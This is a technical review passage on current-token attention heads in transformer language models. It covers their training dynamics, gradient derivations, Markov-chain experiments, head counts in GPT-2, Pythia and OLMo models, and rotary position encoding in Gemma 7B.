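An n-gram is a common run of tokens, and a skip n-gram is one with a gap in it, such as "prevent … from". Wang, Hoogland and colleagues call both multigrams.

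They classified the heads by their behavior at the end of training. They counted a head as a current-token or previous-token head if it attended "strongly and systematically" to that position, but set no numerical threshold. For most other heads, they replaced the head's output with its average and collected the 1,000 predictions that worsened most. They then checked whether these predictions involved repeated sequences, matching brackets, skip n-grams or n-grams. They found two previous-token heads (0:1 and 0:4), one current-token head (0:5), two induction heads (1:6 and 1:7) and eleven multigram heads.

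Their main tool is the local learning coefficient, which measures how tightly the training loss constrains a set of weights. To estimate it for one head, they hold the rest of the model fixed, make small random changes to the head's weights and record how much the loss rises on average:

λ̂ = nβ (average loss after the changes − loss before)

Here n is the number of samples and β controls how strongly the procedure avoids changes that raise the loss. In the simplest case, each weight that affects the loss adds ½ to the coefficient, and each weight that can change freely adds nothing. A high value means that specifying the head takes a lot of information. Heads that had memorized many multigrams scored high, while heads with a simple rule, such as induction or bracket matching, scored low. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues trust the order of these estimates more than their absolute size.

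The way the coefficient changes over training also distinguishes the types of head. When the first-layer curves were clustered into two groups, 0:5 was grouped with the previous-token heads and one unusual multigram head, 0:0. With three groups, either 0:5 or 0:0 split off, depending on the clustering program. Head 0:5 therefore developed differently from most other first-layer heads, though the curves do not show what it was learning.

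### What head 0:5 does

Ablation shows roughly when the model came to depend on head 0:5. The damage from removing the head starts to increase towards the end of LM2, peaks in LM4 and then declines. The model had finished its bigram stage by step 900, thousands of steps before this increase began, so learning bigrams does not explain the head's later importance. Ablation does not show when the attention pattern itself formed, because the label "current-token head" describes the head at the end of training.

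At step 8,500, head 0:5 was helping to predict simple multigrams, but by the end of training it had taken on other roles. To detect such changes, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues also computed each head's coefficient using the predictions of a one-layer model in place of real text. This second coefficient estimates how much the head encodes about patterns simple enough for a single layer. From about LM3 onwards, it fell relative to the ordinary coefficient in all heads. The relative drop was among the largest in 0:5, the previous-token heads and the induction heads.

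The head's final role is uncertain, and Wang, Hoogland and colleagues write that they "do not yet fully understand" it. Removing 0:5 most harms the prediction of several n-grams and possibly of closing brackets, although the head attends to the current token and not to the opening bracket. They found that second-layer multigram heads became much more sensitive to its output towards the end of LM4, then much less sensitive early in LM5. They measured this with K-composition, which compares the directions in which an earlier head writes with those from which a later head computes its keys.

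There is good reason to expect 0:5 to work through the second layer. If each token attended only to itself, the head would add one fixed vector for each token in the vocabulary. A different embedding table could already include that vector, so the head would add nothing new to the model's direct bigram predictions. But it would let the two layers use different vectors for the same token. First-layer heads would receive the plain embedding, while second-layer heads would receive the embedding plus 0:5's output. In a model with no feedforward layers, only attention can make such a change between layers.

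Head 0:5 probably uses position as well as resemblance to find the current token. Common tokens recur many times in a text of 1,024 tokens, yet the head attends almost entirely to the current position rather than to earlier copies of the token, unlike the matching heads of GPT-2 small.

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues trained three more models with different random starting weights, and each developed exactly one current-token head in the first layer (0:6, 0:2 and 0:6). The numbers of previous-token heads and induction heads each varied between one and two. Clusters fitted to the first run mostly carried over to the others, but in one run they did not separate the current-token head from the other heads.

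### A part of the induction circuit?

*Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group at the research organization Timaeus, links 0:5 to induction. The researchers measured what they call susceptibilities, which describe how a head's effect on the loss would change if the training data contained slightly more of a particular token in a particular context. They then looked for groups of heads that respond alike. The strongest pattern is common to all heads and reflects the division of text into words. It accounts for 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second. The second pattern separates heads 0:1, 0:4, 0:5, 1:6 and 1:7 from the others. These are the previous-token heads, the current-token head and the induction heads, and the corresponding heads stood out in all four training runs.

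On this basis, *Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker et al., 2025) includes the current-token head in the induction circuit, which is usually described as having only a previous-token head and an induction head. The second pattern explains just 1.8% of the variation in the first layer and 0.4% in the second, but it recurs across runs, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Still, showing that the heads respond alike is weaker evidence than showing that the induction heads read the output of 0:5. Moreover, the surge in K-composition involved the multigram heads.

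The timing fits a connection with induction. Susceptibilities for repeated sequences begin to change slowly around step 2,000 and rapidly shortly before step 10,000. Removing 0:5 does the most damage in LM4, when the induction heads form.

The training data can also control whether the circuit forms. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) gave more weight in training to the tokens most closely tied to the second pattern, and the induction circuit formed earlier. Giving those tokens less weight delayed the circuit or prevented it. The intervention targets the whole group of heads, so it does not isolate 0:5. A good test of whether a current-token head and the induction circuit belong together would be to check whether the head still appears in the models without the circuit.

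### How a training step can favour the current token

Training changes a head's attention through the gradient of the loss, the direction in which small changes to the weights raise the loss fastest. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, derive this gradient for a single head. Let gₜ be the weighted sum of values at position t, and let uₜ be the gradient of the next-token loss L with respect to gₜ. For each source position j, define

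bₜⱼ = uₜ · vⱼ

Since gₜ is Σⱼ αₜⱼvⱼ, bₜⱼ is the rate at which the loss changes as the attention weight αₜⱼ increases. A negative value means that more attention to j would lower the loss. But more attention to one position means less for the others. Raising the score sₜⱼ changes the weight on position m by

∂αₜₘ/∂sₜⱼ = αₜₘ(δₘⱼ − αₜⱼ)

where δₘⱼ is 1 if m = j and 0 otherwise. Multiplying by bₜₘ and adding up over all positions gives

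∂L/∂sₜⱼ = αₜⱼ(bₜⱼ − b̄ₜ),  with b̄ₜ = Σₘ αₜₘbₜₘ

Gradient descent raises the attention score of a position whose value lowers the loss more than the attention-weighted average value does. *Scaled-Dot-Product Attention as One-Sided Entropic Optimal Transport* (2025) derives the same rule and compares it to REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method that makes an action more likely if it did better than average.

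The effect on the query–key matrix A follows from the chain rule. The score is xₜAxⱼᵀ/√d, and its derivative with respect to A is the table xₜᵀxⱼ/√d. If we treat A as a single set of weights, one step of size η changes it by

ΔA = (η/√d) Σⱼ αₜⱼ(b̄ₜ − bₜⱼ) xₜᵀxⱼ

For the current position, j = t and the table is xₜᵀxₜ. Its diagonal entries are the squares of the coordinates of xₜ, so they are never negative and sum to |xₜ|². When the current token's value is better than average, this term raises the trace of A. The table's off-diagonal entries are products of different coordinates, which can have either sign and tend to cancel over many tokens if the coordinates are uncorrelated. Repeated updates of this kind therefore push A towards what Zhao and colleagues call a Markov matrix.

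The other positions also affect the trace, each in proportion to xₜ · xⱼ, so the trace rises overall when the tokens most similar to the current one are the most useful. Real training updates W_Q and W_K separately. For a small step, this replaces |xₜ|² in the current position's term with |qₜ|² + |kₜ|², which is also never negative, so the effect has the same direction.

Take the text "the cat" and suppose that the next word can only be "sat" or "same". Let the head's output be the scores for these two words, with a value of (1, 0) for "cat" and (0, 1) for "the". At first A is zero, so the head attends equally to both words, its output is (0.5, 0.5) and each continuation gets a probability of 50%. If the text continues with "sat", the gradient of the loss with respect to the output is the predicted probabilities minus the correct answer:

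u = (0.5, 0.5) − (1, 0) = (−0.5, 0.5)

This gives b = −0.5 for "cat" and 0.5 for "the", with an average of zero. The score gradients are −0.25 and 0.25. With the embeddings (1, 0) for "the" and (0, 1) for "cat", a step size of 1 and no division by √d, the matrix A becomes

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 0 | 0 |
| **Row 2** | −0.25 | 0.25 |

Its trace has risen from 0 to 0.25. At "cat", the head now gives 62% of its attention to "cat", and the probability of "sat" has risen to 56%.

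If the text had continued with "same", every sign would be reversed. The trace would fall to −0.25, and the current token would get only 38% of the attention. In real text, this happens wherever an earlier token better predicts the next one, as when an opening bracket many words back determines which closing bracket comes next. Next-token prediction therefore does not inherently favor the current token. The attention pattern that forms depends on which value reduces the remaining error most, averaged over the training data.

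Agarwal and colleagues show that training also moves each value vector in the direction that helps the positions attending to it, in proportion to how much each one attends. A position that attends mostly to itself therefore shapes its own value vector, which makes attending to itself even more useful. An early advantage can grow this way, which may help explain how one head out of eight comes to specialize.

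But the advantage disappears if the direct path through the residual stream already predicts the correct bigram probabilities. Averaged over all occurrences of a token, the predicted probabilities then match the frequencies of the words that follow, so uₜ averages zero. In the first layer of the Timaeus model, vₜ is the same at every occurrence, so bₜₜ also averages zero. Starting from even attention, the current token's score would then rise only if attending to other positions did harm on average, which is the resting-place explanation in terms of gradients. The model had learned bigrams by step 900, so this is another reason to doubt that 0:5 formed to predict them.

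### First-order chains, where the current token is all that matters

Text generated by a first-order Markov chain offers a clean test, because the next token depends only on the current one. In *Attention with Markov*, Makkuva, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on chains of zeros and ones, in which a 0 turns into a 1 with probability p and a 1 into a 0 with probability q. With p = 0.2 and q = 0.3, their basic model, which has one layer with a single attention head followed by a feedforward network, reached the lowest possible loss and gave the right probabilities regardless of earlier tokens.

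The head contributed almost nothing to this. Averaged over five runs, its output was about 1% of the size of the vector that left the attention step, and the residual path carried the current token past it. In their proof that a transformer can reach the lowest loss on any such chain, Makkuva and colleagues also construct a network that ignores attention and uses only the residual path. Zhao and colleagues argue that a model has to concentrate its attention on the current token to predict the next. The result here weakens that argument, because only the current token mattered and the model predicted well with almost no contribution from the head.

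Some of the models got stuck. This happened when the chain tended to alternate, with p + q greater than 1, and the model used the same weights to embed tokens and to produce its predictions, a common practice called weight tying. The correct probability of a 1 after the current token x is

P(1 | x) = p + x(1 − p − q)

so in an alternating chain a 1 makes another 1 less likely. With tied weights, a single vector e both represents the token and reads out the prediction, so the residual path contributes x|e|², which can only make a 1 more likely after a 1. Another part of the network has to reverse this. Makkuva and colleagues prove that there is a local minimum at which the model ignores the current token and predicts the overall frequency of ones, p/(p + q).

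With p = 0.5 and q = 0.8, the paper's tied model settled at this minimum and predicted a 1 after a 0 with a probability of 0.38 instead of 0.5. By the paper's formulas, its loss was 0.666, while the lowest possible loss was 0.619. A head that attended to the current token and wrote back its negative could have corrected the error. But this is a local minimum for all the weights together, so no small change to the head would have lowered the loss and led training to form one. Untying the weights or adding layers solved the problem.

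### When attention is the only route

In a series of small experiments, Ziming Liu did find attention on the current token. In *Sparse attention 5*, Liu (2026) trained a single attention layer without position vectors on bigram data. Its attention was nearly diagonal, except that it split among identical tokens, as expected if a head attends purely by token similarity. Liu describes models with an embedding, an attention layer and an output layer, and does not mention a residual path. Without one, the current token could reach the output only through attention, and the result fits well with that of Makkuva and colleagues. If the models did have a residual path, training produced a current-token head that the task did not require.

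When Liu made every token useless for predicting the next one, attention settled mainly on a marker at the start of the text, or on frequent tokens if there was no marker. So, at least in this model, a head does not automatically attend to the current token when no token is useful.

Learning to select the current token by resemblance can also take time. In Liu's *Sparse attention 1*, a model reads four tokens and has to output the last. With embeddings only two numbers wide, progress stalled at a perplexity of half the vocabulary size, equivalent to guessing among half the tokens. With a vocabulary of four, the embeddings at first formed two pairs, each sharing a direction, so the model could distinguish the pairs but not the tokens within them. It improved further only after the embeddings within each pair separated. Wider embeddings can remove the delay, and Liu knows of no large language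 model that shows it.

The case in which the sign reverses appears in Liu's *Sparse attention 2*. There the model reads two tokens and has to output the first, again without position vectors. Multiplying the query and key weights that Liu reports gives, to the nearest whole number,

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | −196 | 1 |
| **Row 2** | 1 | −218 |

This matrix is close to a large negative multiple of the identity, so attention goes to the other token. Zhao's ratio is about 200 here, but the negative diagonal rules out a Markov head. The task rewarded attention to the earlier token, and training pushed the trace down, as the gradient predicts. The two-token result does not depend on Liu's formula for longer texts, which is less reliable because it gives a perplexity of zero for two tokens, when the lowest possible value is 1.

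### What higher-order chains require

In a chain of order k, the next token depends on the last k tokens, so a model has to bring information forward from earlier positions. Makkuva and colleagues found that their transformers failed to learn such chains unless attention was restricted to a window of recent tokens, and that adding layers did not help.

Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers on Markov Data*, had more success with longer training. They drew each sequence from a new random chain, so the model had to estimate the probabilities from the sequence itself. With one head per layer, two layers were enough for chains of order 4 and three layers for order 8, the highest order they tried. For a chain of order k, the standard theoretical design uses k heads in the first layer, and each attends to a different one of the k previous positions. A second-layer head then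 finds earlier places where the last k tokens also occurred and predicts what followed them. None of the k first-layer heads attends to the current position, because the residual stream already holds that token.

A more compact design does give the current position a place. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two heads in the first layer and one in the second are enough for a chain of any order. One first-layer head summarizes the current token and the k − 1 before it, and the other summarizes the k tokens before the current one. The second-layer head compares the first summary at the end of the text with the second summary at every earlier position, and attends where they match. Within each summary, the weight triples with every step back, so that different sequences give different sums. The current token's share of the first head's attention is therefore

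1 / (1 + 3 + … + 3ᵏ⁻¹) = 2 / (3ᵏ − 1)

This is 100% for order 1, 25% for order 2 and only 2.5% for order 4. At order 1, the first layer consists of a current-token head and a previous-token head, and the second layer is an induction head. Baker and colleagues found the same three types grouped together in the Timaeus model, which suggests that 0:5 puts the current token into a form that the induction heads can compare with the output of the previous-token heads. However, Rajaraman and colleagues prove that a single previous-token head in the first layer is enough at order 1, with the residual stream carrying the current token to the induction head.

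## Mid-sized models: how many current-token heads there are, when they appear and whether they are needed

The two-layer model developed one current-token head among 16. Larger models have more. In a GPT-2-style model with 124 million parameters, current-token heads make up nearly half of the 30 heads whose outputs vary most. Yet language models trained with each token's own value removed from the heads' outputs predict text slightly better than ordinary ones.

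### Counts in three models

Xu counted current-token heads in this 124M model, which was trained on web pages, and in Pythia 160M and Pythia 410M, which were trained on the Pile. The test used 2,000 artificial sequences of 256 tokens. Each contains a random token A followed by a random token B, then filler, and ends with A again. Xu measured where each head attends from the final A.

Before sorting the heads into types, Xu ranks them by how much their outputs vary. A head in these models outputs 64 numbers at the final A, so the 2,000 sequences give a table of 2,000 rows and 64 columns. The singular values σᵢ of this table measure how strongly the outputs extend in each of up to 64 directions. The participation ratio summarises them:

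PR = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ),  with pᵢ = σᵢ² / Σⱼ σⱼ²

The ratio ranges from 1, for a head that writes in the same direction every time, to 64, for a head that uses all 64 directions equally. Xu computes the ratio for copies of the model saved throughout training and adds up the results on a logarithmic time scale. A head therefore ranks high if its output stays varied for much of training.

Xu then compares six attention patterns: current-token (which Xu calls "self"), previous-token, duplicate-token, induction, first-token and local (the tokens two to five places back). Xu labels each top-ranked head with the pattern for which its selectivity score is highest, provided that score is at least 30.

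| Type | 124M model, top 30 of 144 | Pythia 160M, top 30 of 144 | Pythia 410M, top 30 of 384 | Pythia 410M, top 80 of 384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current-token | 14 | 11 | 9 | 18 |
| Previous-token | 9 | 9 | 14 | 25 |
| First-token | 0 | 6 | 3 | 20 |
| Induction | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| No type | 2 | 2 | 3 | 15 |

(The last column adds up to 79 because Xu's breakdown omits one head.)

The ranking is biased towards current-token heads over first-token heads. Token A differs from sequence to sequence, so a head that attends to its own position produces varied outputs, while a head that attends to the first token tends to produce much the same output each time. About 29 heads in the 124M model (20%) are first-token heads, but none of them is in the top 30. So although 14 of the top 30 are current-token heads, we cannot conclude that nearly half of all the model's heads are.

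At least 9.7% of all heads in the 124M model, 7.6% in Pythia 160M and 4.7% in Pythia 410M have current-token attention as their strongest pattern, with a score of 30 or more. These figures are minimums because lower-ranked heads could raise them. Súkeník and colleagues found 6% in GPT-2 medium, which is in the same range, although they counted every head and set a stricter threshold.

The top 80 heads of Pythia 410M make up the same fraction of the model as the top 30 heads of Pythia 160M. Among these heads, the share of current-token heads is 37% in Pythia 160M and about 23% in Pythia 410M, while the share with no type rises from 7% to 19%. Two models are too few to establish a trend.

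Some of these heads may be matching heads, like those in GPT-2 small. The final A always has an earlier copy in the sequence, so a head that attends purely by resemblance would score the same for the current-token and duplicate-token types. If it also attends more to nearby copies, as heads 0.1 and 0.10 of GPT-2 small do, it counts as a current-token head. None of the top 30 heads in the 124M model is a duplicate-token head, so any matching heads among them are probably labelled as current-token heads.

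### What a score of 30 means

The selectivity formula printed in Xu's paper cannot have produced all the scores reported there. For a 256-token text, the formula's baseline is always 1/255, so no score can exceed 255. But Xu reports scores of 27,776 for a previous-token head in the 124M model and about 98 million for one in Pythia 1B.

Such scores are possible if the baseline is the average attention that the head actually gives to the other positions. Xu uses a measured baseline of this kind in a separate test on a 51M model. If a head puts a share a of its attention on the target and the baseline covers all 255 other positions, the score is

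255 × a / (1 − a)

This has no upper limit, because the baseline approaches zero as a approaches 1.

| Attention on the current token | Score with the printed baseline | Score with a measured baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26 | 28 |
| 40% | 102 | 170 |
| 50% | 128 | 255 |
| 99% | 252 | 25,245 |

With either baseline, a head needs to put only about a tenth of its attention on the current token to score 30. Zhao and colleagues set their threshold so that the current token would get more than half of the attention, which corresponds to a score of 128 or 255. Many of the 14 heads may therefore not meet this standard. The comparison is loose, though, because their test uses the model's weights instead of its attention.

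Xu checked the labels by measuring attention from positions 50, 100, 150, 200 and 255. Of the 14 current-token heads in the 124M model, 11 kept their label at all five positions, as did 7 of the 9 previous-token heads. Most of the label changes were between these two types.

Early positions may be a harder test, because a head has fewer tokens to attend to and the baseline is higher. At position 50, counting from zero, a head can attend to 51 tokens. If the baseline reflects this, a head must put 60% of its attention on the current token to score 30 by the printed formula, or 37.5% with a measured baseline. The 11 heads that passed would then attend strongly to the current token, at least near the start of a text.

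### When the heads appear

For the 124M model, Xu dates each head by the first saved copy in which its participation ratio reaches 15. Current-token heads reach it at step 1,257 on average (range 800 to 2,400), induction heads at step 840 (800 to 1,000) and previous-token heads at step 1,556 (800 to 4,600). Training on the web pages lasted 17,600 steps, so the average current-token head reaches 15 about 7% of the way through. The order of the three types is uncertain because their ranges overlap, all starting at step 800.

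These dates show when a head's output becomes varied, which may not be when it starts attending to the current token. First-layer heads in the Pythia models have ratios of about 60 before they have learned anything, because their random attention mixes many tokens. In other heads, the ratio can rise well before the attention pattern forms. The strongest induction head in Pythia 1B had a ratio of 27 after 0.5 billion tokens of training, but it did not pass the threshold for induction until between 1.1 and 6.3 billion tokens.

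Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, tracks the attention patterns themselves in three larger models. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are ordinary transformers. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many feedforward networks, so it uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token. The table shows how many billион tokens each model had been trained on at the first saved copy that reached each milestone.

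| Milestone | Pythia 1B (128 heads) | OLMo 1B (256 heads) | OLMoE (256 heads) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 induction heads (score of 50 or more) | 6 | 23 | 20 |
| 30 current-token heads (score of 30 or more) | 6 | 52 | 20 |
| 30 previous-token heads (score of 30 or more) | 6 | 117 | 20 |
| Half of all heads are first-token heads | 300 | 264 | 419 |

All three models reach 30 current-token heads within about the first 2% of training. The exact timing is uncertain because the saved copies are far apart, and the earliest public copy of OLMoE is at 20 billion tokens. The table does not show that induction heads form before current-token heads in OLMo, since the milestone is three heads for induction and 30 for current-token heads.

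Individual heads can later lose the pattern. With a threshold of 50, OLMoE had 37 current-token heads early in training and 44 at the end, but 22 of the original 37 had dropped out and 29 others had joined. In Pythia 1B and OLMo, fewer than ten dropped out at every threshold Xu used. No first-token head dropped out in any of the three models.

### Is a head the right thing to count?

All these counts assume that a head is a meaningful unit. To test this, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weight matrices of a four-layer, 67M language model into simpler parts in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, choosing the parts so that only a few matter for any given token. One head gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token, so most researchers would call it a previous-token head. But Bushnaq and colleagues traced this behavior to a query part and a key part that span several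 heads in the layer. When they removed the query part, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head of that layer that had attended to them strongly.

If current-token attention works the same way, a count of heads can be too high or too low. One mechanism spread across six heads would count as six current-token heads, or as none if each head put only 8% of its attention on the current token. A head can also behave differently from token to token. The previous-token head that Bushnaq and colleagues examined seems to attend more to the current token at punctuation marks, which an average over all tokens would hide.

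A head that finds its own position by distance alone should have the same attention pattern in every text. In *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, Li, Tai and colleagues (2026) looked for heads whose patterns hardly vary. Halfway through training a 124M model, they replaced the attention of the most stable quarter of its heads with a fixed average pattern, which raised perplexity by only 0.77%. These heads gave 19.0% of their attention to the most recent 64 tokens, compared with 40.7% for other heads in the same layers. They therefore gave the current token at most 19% on average, and most of them spread their attention widely. Any strong current-token heads in this model are probably few, or have patterns that vary with the text, as those of a matching head would.

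A head's behavior on Xu's artificial sequences may not carry over to other texts. Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, measured how much each head contributes on natural documents, weighting the attention each token receives by the size of what the head writes from it. Across 67 models, the ranking of a model's heads on one document had an average correlation of 0.95 with the ranking over its other documents. The distribution of these contributions over the layers had a correlation of only 0.37 between models with different architectures. These results make it more plausible that heads behave consistently from text to text, but they give no reason to expect the same number of current-token heads in other models. The measure combines the attention a token gives itself with the attention it gets from later tokens,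 so it does not directly test current-token attention.

### Training without the token's own value

A model might have current-token heads without needing them. The largest test of this in next-token models is Zhai's, which removes from each head's output the component that points in the direction of the current token's own value vector. Zhai trained models with 0.7, 1.4 and 2.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, each with and without the change. The changed models had lower training and validation losses at all three sizes, though Zhai shows the losses only as curves. The comparison somewhat favored the ordinary models, because Zhai tuned the learning rate for them and reused it for the changed ones.

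The advantage persisted at four learning rates and grew as Zhai lengthened the training texts from 512 to 16,384 tokens. Results on individual tests were less consistent than the averages. The 1.4B model, for example, dropped from 65.5% to 62.3% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and the largest model lost 1.5 points on questions about social situations.

These results show that the models do not need the removed component, but attention on the diagonal is only one of its sources. If v̂ᵢ is the current token's value scaled to length 1, the removed amount is

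yᵢ · v̂ᵢ = αᵢᵢ|vᵢ| + Σⱼ<ᵢ αᵢⱼ(vⱼ · v̂ᵢ)

The first term comes from the current token, and the sum comes from earlier tokens with similar values. Suppose all values have length 1, the head gives the current token 20% of its attention, and each earlier token's value has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with the current token's value. The current token then contributes 0.20 and the earlier tokens contribute 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, so more than half of what Zhai's method removes comes from earlier tokens.

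Basavaraj and Kumar (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery*, measured this overlap in nine pretrained models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The cosine similarity between a head's output and the current token's value averaged 0.48 in GPT-2 small and 0.34 in Pythia 6.9B. When they compared the output with the value of a random earlier token instead, 48% to 63% of the similarity remained. About half of the resemblance Zhai noticed is therefore not specific to the current token.

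Basavaraj and Kumar also tested whether the direction of the removal matters. They trained three versions of a small model with 50.9 million parameters on about 400 million tokens. One was an ordinary model, one could remove the component along the token's own value, and one could remove a component along an arbitrary fixed direction. In the last two versions, each head learned how much to remove, starting from zero. They repeated the comparison with eight random seeds, and with each seed all three versions had the same starting weights and training texts.

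| Version | Average change in validation loss (nats) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Removal along the token's own value | −0.0029 | −0.0040 to −0.0017 |
| Removal along an arbitrary direction | +0.0011 | −0.0003 to +0.0024 |

The benefit is small, equivalent to about 0.3% lower perplexity, but it depends on the direction. The heads learned to remove only part of the component, between 14% and 47% on average depending on the layer, so the best-performing models in this experiment kept most of it. This suggests that the component still has some use, at least in a model of this size after short training.

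In a trained model, a head's own-value component may matter more, because later layers have adapted to it. Basavaraj and Kumar removed it from one head at a time in GPT-2 small and two Pythia models. In GPT-2 small, the removal tended to affect the loss more in heads whose output more closely resembled the token's own value, with a rank correlation of 0.46. The correlation was only 0.15 in Pythia 160M and about zero in Pythia 410M, where the measured effects were less reliable. A strong resemblance is therefore not evidence that the component is redundant.

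Masking the attention diagonal would test current-token attention more directly, since it leaves the contributions of earlier tokens intact. Basavaraj and Kumar wrote code for this version but did not include it in the three-way comparison. The existing experiments show that next-token models can learn well with less of the token's own value in their heads' outputs, but not what would happen if a trained model lost its current-token heads.

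### Resting on the current token or on the first

Language models usually put surplus attention on the first token, which is a reason to doubt that current-token attention is just surplus. Basavaraj and Kumar report that in GPT-2 small, later positions give the first token about 40% of their attention on average.

With Zhai's change, a head that puts all its attention on its own token outputs zero, because its output would otherwise be exactly v and the change subtracts the component along v. This makes the current token an ideal position to attend to when a head has nothing to add, which might explain the improvement. It is unlikely to be the whole explanation, however, because the changed version of the 1.3B model kept its advantage when Zhai added learned positions for this purpose to both versions.

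First-token attention largely disappears when a model has another way to switch off its heads. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, trained 7B models on 100 billion tokens with and without gates, which scale a head's output up or down depending on the current representation. Giving each head its own gate reduced their measure of first-token attention from 46.0% to 6.4%, while perplexity stayed at 10.1. Gates that did not depend on the input had little effect. This is strong evidence that first-token attention serves to reduce a head's output when that output would not be useful. If current-token attention served the same purpose, gates should reduce it too, but the paper reports results only for first-token attention.

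Heads most plausibly use the current token as a resting place in the first two layers. Xu found no first-token heads in those layers in Pythia 1B, OLMo or OLMoE at any stage of training. A finding by Sun and colleagues in Llama 2 7B may explain why. The feedforward network in the second layer gives the first token extreme values, which later heads can use to recognize it. Heads in the first two layers run before this, so they lack that signal. The current-token heads that researchers have examined most closely, in GPT-2 small and the two-layer model, are all in the first layer. However, the matching heads in GPT-2 small have a known use, so resting cannot be the general explanation for current-token heads even in the first layer.

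OLMo had at least 30 current-token heads after 52 billion tokens of training, when it still had no first-token heads. If these heads used the current token only as a resting place until a better one became available, they should have stopped attending to it once first-token attention spread, but few did. This is evidence against the resting explanation, though not conclusive, because a head still counts as a current-token head if it keeps about 11% of its attention on the current token and moves the rest to the first token.

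Attending to the current token sometimes helps create an attention sink, a token on which other tokens can put spare attention. Sun and colleagues found that full stops and line breaks attend heavily to themselves in the early layers, whatever comes before them. This keeps most of the context out of their vectors, so the same token goes through nearly the same transformation each time. The same is true of the first token of a text. The feedforward network then gives full stops and line breaks the same extreme values as the first token, and heads in later layers can use them as sinks.

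A head can also split its attention between the current token and the first token. If the first token's value vector is close to zero, a head that puts 30% of its attention on the current token and 70% on the first writes about 30% of what it would write if it attended only to the current token. The head can vary how strongly it transforms the current token by shifting attention between the two. Sun and colleagues observed that heads with strong first-token attention otherwise attend mainly to nearby tokens, which is compatible with such a split. Some heads that Xu classifies as first-token heads may therefore be current-token heads that are mostly inactive on the test sequences.

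## Gemma 7B: attending to the current position through rotary encoding

The matching heads in GPT-2 small attend to the current token because it resembles itself, so some of their attention goes to earlier copies of the same word. Gemma 7B, an open language model that Google released in 2024, has heads without this weakness. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Round and Round We Go!* that these heads use the model's position encoding to find the current position by distance alone.

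### How rotary encoding works

GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token's embedding. Rotary encoding leaves the embeddings alone and changes the queries and keys. It splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow in a plane, and turns the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. Pair p turns by gₚ radians per token:

gₚ = 10,000^(−2(p − 1)/d)

where d is the length of the query. In Gemma 7B d is 256, so there are 128 pairs. The fastest turns by 1 radian (about 57 degrees) per token and the slowest by roughly 1/10,000 of a radian.

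The dot product of two arrows depends on their lengths and the angle between them. With the query at position i and the key at position j, the turning changes that angle by (i − j)gₚ, so each pair adds

|qₚ| |kₚ| cos(φₚ + (i − j)gₚ)

to the score, where φₚ is the angle between the arrows before turning. The absolute positions cancel and only the distance i − j remains.

The simplest way to favour the current position is to make the query and the key equal, so that φₚ is zero and every pair contributes most at distance 0. The table shows the contribution of the fastest pair, for arrows of length 1, and the average contribution of the 4 fastest and the 16 fastest pairs in a model with Gemma's frequencies.

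| Distance | Fastest pair | 4 fastest pairs | 16 fastest pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| 2 | −0.42 | −0.23 | 0.31 |
| 6 | 0.96 | 0.58 | −0.40 |
| 7 | 0.75 | 0.88 | −0.21 |
| 44 | 1.00 | 0.08 | −0.03 |

A full turn is 6.28 radians, so the fastest pair, which turns 1 radian per token, is nearly back at its starting angle after 6 tokens and almost exactly back after 44. The four fastest pairs turn at similar speeds, between 0.81 and 1 radian per token, so combining them only moves the near-repeat from distance 6 to distance 7. The speeds of 16 pairs differ enough to cancel the near-repeat, but the score then falls less at distance 1. A sharp current-token head therefore needs fast pairs to distinguish the current token from the previous one, and a range of speeds to distinguish it from more distant ones.

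The range of speeds also keeps the required scores realistic. A head that used only the fastest pair would need a self-score of about 32,000 to put the current token 5 points ahead of the token 44 places back. With the 16 pairs, a self-score of 25 puts the current token 5 points ahead of the previous token, which has the next-highest score in the table.

Whether a head with rotary encoding attends to the current position, the previous one or neither depends on its learned weights, because the encoding does not favour nearby tokens by itself. Barbero and colleagues prove that if queries and keys are random and independent, the expected attention score is zero at every distance. They also prove that for any query and any distance, some key makes the score highest at exactly that distance.

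### The heads in Gemma 7B

A pair can add at most |qₚ| |kₚ| to the score, so Barbero and colleagues measured the average length of each query and key pair over ten quotations from Shakespeare to find out which frequencies Gemma uses. In most layers the slow pairs were by far the longest, and the fast ones mattered mainly in the first and last layers. Heads 5 and 8 of the first layer (counting from one) had unusually long fast pairs. Head 5 attends purely to the current position and head 8 to the previous one. A head in the last layer also attends purely to the current position, again mostly through the fastest pairs.

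Length sets only an upper limit, because two long arrows at right angles contribute nothing. Barbero and colleagues therefore compared the heads' actual scores with the highest scores possible for queries and keys of the same length. These are their figures for one token of an example text:

| Head | Highest possible score | Score with own position | Score with previous position |
|---|---|---|---|
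| First layer, head 5 | 203.65 | 156.93 | 76.67 |
| Last layer, current-token head | 112.43 | 96.52 | 32.51 |
| First layer, head 8 | 79.13 | 5.21 | 35.31 |

In both current-token heads, the self-score is close to the maximum, so the query and key point in nearly the same direction. The 80-point gap in head 5 leaves the previous token with almost no attention. Head 8 is further from its maximum, probably because its weights must compensate for one token's worth of rotation in every pair.

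Barbero and colleagues do not explain why Gemma learned the current-token heads. They note that such a head behaves much like a residual connection and suggest that it may be a training "bug". But head 5 can add a second table of bigram scores, since it is in the first layer and Gemma adds no position vectors to its embeddings.

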